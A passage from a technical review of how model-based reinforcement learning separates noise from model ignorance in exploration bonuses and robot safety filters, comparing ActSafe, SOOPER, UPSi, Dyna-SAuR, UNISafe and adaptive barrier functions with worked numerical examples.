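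The paper proves that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained about the weights, and that it is zero only when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes that the likelihood of the data depends on the weights only through the mean squared error. This lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger gain earns a larger reward, although the paper describes the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. The error model is needed because comparing the new error with a single earlier model's error could give a negative reward even when the agent had learned something.

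On the handwritten digits, the rewards for both kinds of transition reached zero after about 150 training steps. When the predicted noise was subtracted, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues do, this took about 400 steps, and the two kinds of transition earned different rewards until then. Across three versions of a maze with 2,176 places to visit, the falling-error agent visited 1,348 on average. That was 95 more than the next-best method, and the lead came from the two noisy versions.

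The test most similar to a robot with a small state used a simulated car on a hill, with the car's position and speed as the state. In the noisy version, one of the agent's actions froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of possible states that each agent visited over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Falling error | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
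| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

Noise reduced the falling-error agent's coverage least. In the noisy version, it led the disagreement agent by six points, but that lead is small compared with the variation between runs, and the disagreement agent did better of the two without noise. For a robot with a small state, these results are not a strong reason to abandon the ensemble.

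A decrease in prediction error also can't replace the epistemic estimate in a constraint. The agent receives the reward only after it has acted, and the size of the reward doesn't indicate how wrong the next prediction might be. The robot needs to know how wrong that prediction might be before it takes a step beside a drop.

### Separate weights in one planner

Vlastelica and colleagues combine a bonus, a noise penalty and a safety constraint in one planner. It chooses the sequence of actions that minimizes

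task cost + w_A ∑ √(aleatoric variance) − w_E ∑ √(epistemic variance) + w_S × (number of unsafe steps)

The sums run over the steps of the plan, and a step is unsafe if the predicted chance of a violation exceeds a limit δ. Depeweg and colleagues also weighted the two uncertainties separately, and penalizing noise heavily worked best on their wind turbine. But they penalized epistemic uncertainty, whereas this planner rewards it. Their penalty makes sense for a controller that can't collect more data.

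The planner simulates rollouts with particles that switch networks at every step. After a few steps, the particles are in different states, so differences between their predictions reflect noise as well as disagreement between the networks. To avoid this, Vlastelica and colleagues also follow a trajectory of mean predictions and compare the networks along it. Their epistemic estimate is the variance of the networks' predicted means plus the variance of their predicted variances, so it includes the disagreement about noise that the standard variance split leaves out. But for a position in metres, the first term is in square metres and the second is in metres to the fourth power. Switching to centimetres would multiply the first by 10,000 and the second by 100 million, so their relative weight depends on the units.

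The planner estimates the chance of a violation by fitting a normal distribution to the particles at each step. This estimate includes both kinds of uncertainty, but switching networks during a rollout lets their errors partly cancel, as in the earlier ten-step example. The planner can therefore underestimate the risk from an error that persists throughout the rollout.

They tested the planner in the maze with three bridges over lava. Without the bonus, the agent settled on the shorter bridge without walls and explored little else. With the bonus, it covered much more of the maze. They then used a model trained on this wider data to compare planning methods over 50 runs. The planner of Chua and colleagues, which minimizes the average cost over the particles, reached the goal in 58% of runs because it sometimes tried the windy bridge. Adding a penalty on noise raised the success rate to as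 much as 96%, but when the penalty was too large, the agent became so cautious that it moved slowly.

Both planners used the same model, so this comparison is good evidence for the noise penalty. The case for leaving noise out of the bonus relies more on argument than on experiment. Vlastelica and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for noise could get stuck at the windy bridge, but their main experiments don't include such an agent.

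The planner also worked in other noisy tasks. A running robot that had to stay below a simulated ceiling broke the height limit far less often than with Chua and colleagues' planner. A robot arm with an unreliable grip over part of a table learned to slide a box through that part and lift it only where the grip was steady. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of runs, even with considerable noise. But in the arm task and another with a four-legged robot, the planner used copies of the noisy simulator instead of learned networks. Those two tasks therefore show how the planner behaves when its predictions are accurate, but they don't test whether an ensemble can make such predictions.

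### ActSafe

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) prove a safety guarantee for exploration in *ActSafe*. Their method is optimistic about information and pessimistic about safety. Each episode has a cost, such as 1 for every collision, and the expected total must stay within a budget d. The model provides a mean prediction μ(s, a) and an epistemic standard deviation e(s, a). A function f is a plausible description of the average dynamics if, for each state variable and at every state and action,

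|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β e(s, a)

where β sets the level of confidence. In each exploration episode, ActSafe considers only policies that it can show to be safe by checking the cost under the worst plausible function. Among these, it picks the policy expected to collect the largest sum of e along its trajectory, assuming the plausible function that makes this sum largest. After a set number of episodes, it switches to maximizing the task reward under the same kind of constraint.

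The bonus therefore depends on epistemic uncertainty, while the constraint covers both kinds, because ActSafe averages the cost over the noise for each plausible function. On gravel, some plausible functions initially predict that the robot will go over the edge, and data from elsewhere in the yard rule them out. On ice, learning doesn't remove the 3.9% chance of a fall per stride. If a fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per episode, the robot could take two strides along the ice path but not three. A limit on expected cost can therefore still allow some risk of accidents, and an engineer would have to set the budget below 0.039 to close the ice path fully.

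The guarantee has two parts, which hold together with high probability. The expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. After enough episodes, the policy is also within a chosen tolerance ε of the best one that ActSafe can reach by expanding its initial set of safe policies. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The dynamics and the cost change at a limited rate as the state and action change.
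- The noise is normal, independent between steps and equally large everywhere. (As and colleagues say that their framework can also handle noise that varies.)
- At least one safe policy is known at the start.
- The dynamics are smooth in a technical sense that lets a Gaussian process provide correct values of μ, e and β.

The bound on the number of episodes is very loose. It grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

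The noise level also affects how quickly the set of safe policies can grow. ActSafe adds a policy if it is close enough to one already known to be safe. The distance between them includes the term L‖a − a′‖/σ, capped at 1, where a and a′ are the two policies' actions, L limits how quickly the dynamics change, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A larger σ reduces the distance because noise makes the policies' outcomes harder to tell apart. Mistaking ignorance for noise only made the robot beside the drop too cautious, but here it could break the safety guarantee. If the estimate of σ included bias, the distance would be too small, and ActSafe could accept an unsafe policy.

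### How ActSafe performs

As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Each agent explored for ten episodes. ActSafe never broke the safety constraints. A version without pessimism, which planned with only the mean prediction, did break them, as did OPAX, which explores without regard to safety. ActSafe's final reward was lower than theirs.

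For tasks with camera images, a simplified version of the method uses an ensemble of neural networks. Instead of searching for the worst plausible function, it adds λ times the networks' disagreement to the cost at each step, with λ set by hand. It also redraws the network at every step of a rollout. The proof doesn't cover these changes. The agent also collected its first 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour.

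On standard navigation tasks, this version broke the constraints much less than three earlier methods but earned slightly lower rewards than the best of them. In a separate test, the agent trained in one simulation and moved to another with different motors and floor friction. The transfer was not always safe if either pessimism or an optimizer designed to respect the constraints was missing.

The constraint sometimes helped exploration. On a version of the cart task that rewarded the agent only near its goal, ActSafe learned enough in 1 million steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million, probably because OPAX also explored states that ActSafe ruled out as unsafe.

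These experiments show that pessimism prevents many violations, but not how much separating the two kinds of uncertainty contributes, because none of the comparisons replaced epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty. The results with images also depend on whether disagreement is a good guide to error in a network that predicts a compressed representation of the image. *Biased Dreams* (2026) questions the assumption that uncertainty in such a representation reflects how reliable predictions are over many steps.

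### Exploring while doing the task

ActSafe may do its task badly while it explores, because its bonus ignores the task reward. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their method, SOOPER, explores and pursues the task reward at the same time. It starts with a cautious policy that is known to be safe but performs poorly. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then returning to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead. For example, if the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the cautious policy would take over if the pessimistic estimate were 5.

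The pessimistic estimate includes a penalty on epistemic uncertainty at every step. In the safety proof, this penalty is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. All else being equal, doubling the assumed standard deviation would halve the penalty, so bias absorbed into the noise estimate could weaken this guarantee too. In simulated benchmarks, SOOPER was safer and performed better than the methods Wendl and colleagues compared it with. They also tested it on real hardware.

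Both methods learn in separate episodes that each start from a fresh initial state, but a robot in a yard may have nobody to carry it back to a starting point. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for a robot that learns in one continuous run. They assume bounded noise and require every plan to stay within the safety limits and end in a known safe region for all plausible dynamics and all possible noise, which is stricter than limiting expected cost.

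The plan must also reach a point of high uncertainty under at least one plausible function. The real robot may not reach that point, since the function may be wrong, but the attempt still yields useful data. If the robot stays close to the planned trajectory, it collects data near the uncertain point. If it strays further than noise and small model errors could explain, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the robot has collected data there.

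This method can explore to any tolerance the engineer chooses when there is no noise, but noise imposes a lower limit on the tolerance, proportional to the largest possible disturbance. The guarantee of full exploration therefore does not cover paths that come closer to the edge than this limit, however much data the robot collects.

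## Safety filters and formal guarantees that rely on the split

ActSafe averages the cost over the noise but checks it under the worst function that fits the data. Formal verification, which aims to prove that a controller keeps a system safe, often makes a similar split. It describes noise by probabilities or a bounded disturbance, and ignorance by a set of possible models. The models in the set have no probabilities assigned to them, so a guarantee must hold for every one.

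### Probabilities and sets of models

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) combine the two descriptions in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*. They design controllers for systems with random noise and with parameters, such as a mass, known only to within a range. Their method divides the continuous states into regions. For each region and action, it computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving to each other region. These bounds define an interval Markov decision process, which covers both uncertainties at a confidence level the user sets. The method then picks a controller by its guaranteed probability of success. In their benchmarks, accounting for epistemic uncertainty made the controllers more robust to changes in the parameters.

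Suppose the robot's next stride is predicted to end 0.5 m from the drop on average, but this average could be wrong by up to 0.1 m in either direction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.28 m, the chance of a fall is between 1.6% and 7.7%, depending on the error. Treating the error as extra noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m gives a single estimate of about 4.6%. A rule that allows a 5% risk would accept the stride based on this estimate, even though the risk could be as high as 7.7%. An ensemble that absorbs a 0.1 m bias into its noise estimate would give the verifier only the single estimate, not the interval.

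Assuming a bounded disturbance means the plan must be safe for every noise value up to a limit. This requirement uses no probabilities, but it is much stricter. With a limit of three standard deviations, the robot could never plan to end a stride within 0.84 m of the drop.

### How UPSi builds a safe plan

Frauenknecht and colleagues treat noise as a bounded disturbance in their safety filter, UPSi. The filter keeps its plans away from states and actions where the ensemble's predictions differ too much, rather than planning over a set of models.

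UPSi first fuses the networks' predictions with Infoprop's precision-weighted formulas. These give a mean m*, a noise variance v* and a disagreement d around m*. For one state variable, the filter then computes

G = v* / (v* + d)

Infoprop uses this ratio as its Kalman gain. It is close to 1 when noise accounts for nearly all the uncertainty and close to 0 when disagreement does. With several variables, v* and d become matrices, and UPSi averages the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix G. A state and action belong to the certain set if this average is at least a threshold ξ.

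Next, the filter predicts a trajectory by feeding m* back into the model, and surrounds it with a tube meant to contain every state the real system could reach. The tube is an ellipsoid at each step. For a single variable, the formula reduces to a simple rule for its half-width r:

r′ = |F| r + √(ε v*) + e

F is the factor by which the dynamics stretch a small deviation from the plan, including the effect of any feedback controller that steers the system back toward it. The constant ε limits the squared size of each noise draw, and e bounds the error from treating the dynamics as linear near the plan. The half-widths add up because the worst-case noise pushes in the same direction at every step. Disagreement does not appear in the formula, so it affects the plan only through the certain set.

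The filter then searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. The sequence must meet three conditions:

- The whole tube stays within the safety limits.
- The tube ends in a terminal set, where a controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
- Every state and action in the tube belongs to the certain set.

The system carries out only the first action, and the filter solves the problem again at the next step.

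Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every reachable state under three assumptions. Within the certain set, every network must predict at least as much noise as there is, and the bias must be negligible. The dynamics, the noise and G must also change smoothly, with known limits on how fast they change. A second theorem states that once the filter has found a safe plan, it will always find another, but this requires further assumptions, including that the certain set never shrinks as data accumulate.

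They argue that suitable starting values for the predicted variances can enforce the first assumption, and that the second typically holds if the networks are flexible enough. Neither argument is fully convincing. Large starting variances don't stop a network from later memorizing its data, which drives the variances toward zero. Jiménez and colleagues also found a large shared bias in networks that were flexible enough to represent the true curve.

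### Tests on cartpole, pendulum and drone

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the tube on cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained five networks on 30,000 rollouts, gave the filter the true noise limit and smoothness constants, and assumed that the model stayed within the certain set. They then simulated the real system 100,000 times from one starting state, and the tube contained the reachable states throughout the prediction. This supports the tube formula when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether G can identify where they hold, because the abundant data left little disagreement between the networks' predictions.

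The learning experiments use a simplified filter that lacks the formal guarantee. It checks certainty only along the central trajectory and uses no feedback controller. It estimates the terminal set from earlier successful plans and allows constraint violations at a heavy penalty. If it finds no plan, it continues with the previous plan, and when that runs out, it passes on the agent's action unfiltered.

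The practical version also adds variances instead of half-widths:

q′ = F²q + v*

and uses √(εq) as the half-width. With F = 1, a noise variance of 0.04 m² and the ε used for cartpole, both versions give a half-width of 0.62 m after one step if we ignore the linearization error. After ten steps, the rigorous tube has a half-width of 6.2 m and the practical one 2.0 m. The narrower tube makes sense if the noise is independent, since ten large shocks in the same direction are very unlikely.

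The three tasks were swinging up a pendulum, moving the cartpole to a goal, and flying a drone to a target height without tilting too far. The experiments compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter that doesn't restrict plans to a certain set. UPSi led to fewer constraint violations during training, especially on cartpole and the drone, and its agents earned about the same reward as agents without a filter. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest of eight runs.

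| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPSi's certainty threshold ξ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| UPSi's half-width, in standard deviations | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Training steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
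| Computing time per plan, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

The paper describes the drone's tube as covering 40% of the predicted distribution, which is the chance that all twelve state variables stay inside it together. The tube is more conservative than this figure suggests, because it extends 3.2 standard deviations each way for each of the two tilt angles that the safety limits restrict. The pendulum's tube is the least conservative, at 1.6 standard deviations.

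Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that XMPSC did worse because nothing stops it from exploiting errors in the model. This is plausible, but they did not test UPSi with only the certainty constraint removed. UPSi also changed the agent's actions more often, and its settings came from a grid search on these tasks, while XMPSC used the settings its developers had reported as best. The results are good evidence for the filter as a whole but weaker evidence for G. The drone version is far too slow for a real drone.

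### Testing the assumptions with numbers

Suppose the noise variance is 0.04 m² and the disagreement is 0.02 m². The certainty score G is then 0.67, and UPSi would reject the state and action at any of the thresholds above. Now suppose the networks also share a bias of 0.4 m and treat it as noise, which raises their noise estimate to 0.20 m². G rises to 0.91 and passes, even though the model is worse.

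The tube also widens, which offers some protection. At 3.1 standard deviations, its half-width after one step grows from 0.62 to 1.38 m. The real outcome can be at most 0.4 + 0.62 = 1.02 m from the predicted mean, so it stays inside the tube. If F is 1 and the bias points the same way at every step, the rigorous tube still contains the real system, because the tube's half-width grows by 1.38 m per step and the system can move at most 1.02 m per step away from the predicted mean.

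The practical tube fails in this example. Its half-width grows as 1.38√n, while the bias alone shifts the real system by 0.4n. The two are equal after 12 steps. After 15 steps, the length of the cartpole plans, the average outcome is 6.0 m from the predicted one, which is outside the tube's half-width of 5.4 m. The simplification that makes the filter less restrictive also removes its protection against absorbed bias.

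Understated noise causes the opposite problem. If the true variance is 0.04 and two networks predict 0.01 and 0.04, the fused estimate is 0.016. A tube meant to extend 3.1 standard deviations then extends only 1.96 true standard deviations. If the noise is normal, about 5% of one-step outcomes fall outside the tube instead of 0.2%. Using the largest predicted variance would recover the true variance here, but it would make the filter more cautious wherever one network overstates the noise.

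Low noise estimates also reduce G, so the certain set can sometimes catch this error. With a disagreement of 0.003, G is 0.93 for the correct variance and 0.84 for the fused one, which is below a threshold of 0.9. When the networks agree, G is 1 whatever the noise estimate, so the certain set can't catch the error.

Because G is a ratio, the same threshold allows very different errors on different surfaces. At ξ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the networks' disagreement can be up to a third of the noise's standard deviation. The filter would accept ice with 28 cm of noise where the networks disagree by 9 cm, and reject concrete with 1 cm of noise where they disagree by 5 mm. This is reasonable for a single step, because the tube on ice is much wider than 9 cm. But over a long plan, a 9 cm error in the same direction at every step could matter, and the tube doesn't account for it.

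Averaging G over the state variables creates a larger gap. Cartpole has four state variables, so if G is 1 for three of them and 0 for the pole's angle, the average is 0.75, which passes the threshold of 0.7. The drone has twelve, so its average could reach 0.92 and pass the threshold of 0.9 even with complete ignorance of roll, one of the two angles that the safety constraint limits.

The same happens if the networks split into two groups, with some predicting ice and others firm ground. If they predict equal noise, all their disagreement lies along one direction in the state space, and the average for twelve variables can't fall below 11/12, however far apart the two groups' predictions are. Infoprop avoids the averaging problem by checking each variable separately. UPSi could do the same by computing v*/(v* + d) for each variable and requiring every value to pass.

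### Three other filters

Dyna-SAuR, from *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, learns a safety filter by trial and error inside the dynamics model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter for robots that rely on camera images. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) uses an ensemble to adjust how cautious an existing filter is. The methods differ in how they measure epistemic uncertainty, set the limit on it, and handle noise.

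| Filter | Measure of ignorance | Source of the limit | Treatment of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPSi | Ratio G | Grid search | Bounded disturbance |
| Dyna-SAuR | Entropy left after Infoprop's update | Percentile of values on training data | Random draws in rollouts |
| UNISafe | Jensen–Rényi divergence | Held-out trajectories | Expected outcome |
| Adaptive barrier functions | Jensen–Rényi divergence | Held-out trajectories | Worst 1% of predicted outcomes |

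In Dyna-SAuR, a network sets a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions for each state. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one. During training, the network receives a reward of 1 for every safe step and a penalty of 100 if the system fails or leaves the certain set. A state's score can't exceed 100. A correct score of 90 would mean that, under the model, the expected number of steps before either event is at least 298.

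The researchers tested it on cartpole and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables. It had at most one-hundredth as many failures as each of three other methods, including an Infoprop agent without a filter. On cartpole, it failed at most once in each of ten runs. But the count excludes failures during initial data collection, which had no safety constraints and took 30,000 steps on cartpole and 4 million on Walker, compared with 40,000 steps in each later round of learning. A real robot would need a safe source of initial data.

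They also tested directly whether the certain set contains only accurate predictions. On two slices through cartpole's state space, they tried 32 actions in each of 6,561 states and compared the predicted next state with the true one. For all five models tested, every prediction in the certain set had an error below 0.01. The region of accurate predictions was considerably larger than the certain set, so the limit was cautious. This is stronger evidence than a low failure count because it compares the estimate with the actual error. But cartpole moves smoothly, and the check did not include Walker, whose feet repeatedly hit the ground. Networks are more likely to share a bias around such sudden contacts.

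The UNISafe filter compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how they will change. It counts a predicted step as a failure if a classifier recognizes a hazard or if the ensemble's Jensen–Rényi divergence exceeds a limit. It then learns how close the robot will come to failure even if the robot acts as safely as possible from then on. A backup policy takes over when the agent's proposed action would bring the robot too close to failure.

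Seo and colleagues set the limit by conformal prediction, which ranks scores from held-out data. Each held-out trajectory's score is a chosen high quantile of its per-step scores. With 99 trajectories and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is the 95th-smallest score. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it. This bounds false alarms on familiar data but not missed detections on unfamiliar data, since an ensemble whose networks always agreed would meet the guarantee without ever detecting anything.

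In a simulated driving task, the filter classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 0.94 using divergence and 0.93 using disagreement. Raising the divergence limit by 0.3 reduced the accuracy to 0.71, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced it to 0.90, so the choice of limit affected accuracy more than the choice of measure.

The measures differed more in a second task, where a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack without toppling it. The table gives percentages over 1,000 starting positions.

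| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known hazards only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| With predicted noise | 64 | 25 | 11 | 39 |
| With disagreement | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |
| With Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |

The last two rows differ in success by more than chance would explain, but their difference in failures is small enough to be chance. Seo and colleagues call the disagreement version "total uncertainty" and attribute its caution to noise. By the σ²/n rule, disagreement tends to be larger where the noise is larger, even though it doesn't include the noise itself, whereas the divergence measures disagreement relative to the noise. This difference would explain why the disagreement version stepped in more often.

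They also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with 720 recorded trajectories for training. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that covered only known hazards.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still mispredict a familiar step, and that their safety analysis uses the expected outcome without modelling noise explicitly. Such a filter might allow the icy path beside the drop once the networks' predictions about the ice agree, even though about 4% of strides there would go over the edge.

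**Adaptive barrier functions.** A control barrier function h is positive when the system is safe, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter limits how fast it can shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

At 1 m from an obstacle, α = 0.5 per second allows an approach speed of 0.5 m/s and α = 2 allows 2 m/s. A small α makes the robot slow, while a large one may bring it so close that it can't brake in time. Kim and colleagues choose α while the robot is moving. For each candidate α, their four networks predict a safety loss over the next stretch of motion and how long the robot would move slowly, but they don't predict the next state.

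A candidate must pass two tests. The networks' Jensen–Rényi divergence must be below a limit, set by conformal prediction from 200,000 trajectories for each system. Each network's average over the worst 1% of its predicted losses must also be acceptable. For a normal distribution, this average is the mean plus 2.67 standard deviations. If one network predicts a loss of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another predicts 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their averages are 0.87 and 1.03. If the largest acceptable average is 1, the candidate fails because of the second network. The second test uses probabilities for the noise and treats the networks as a set of possible models, as Badings and colleagues do with uncertain parameters.

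In simulations of wheeled vehicles and aircraft, the method was less cautious than controllers with a fixed α and kept collisions rare. It also had fewer safety failures than controllers with a large fixed α and several other methods of adapting α. The guarantee covers only the risk that the networks predict, so it gives no protection if all of them underestimate the loss. If no candidate passes, the controller gradually reduces α, but Kim and colleagues say there is no safety guarantee when it does this.

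### Absorbed bias in the four filters

In the earlier example of five networks with a disagreement of 0.02, the Jensen–Rényi divergence falls from 0.21 to 0.05 if absorbed bias raises their noise estimate from 0.04 to 0.20. A biased prediction is then more likely to count as familiar. The second test in the barrier-function method could still reject it, because a larger predicted variance raises the worst-case loss, but UNISafe has no such test.

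Dyna-SAuR's measure changes in the opposite direction. The variance left after Infoprop's update rises from 0.013 to 0.018, which adds about 0.2 bits of entropy and makes the filter slightly stricter. But if the networks agree completely, the epistemic checks in all four filters miss their shared bias, and only a wide enough allowance for noise can keep the robot away from the edge.
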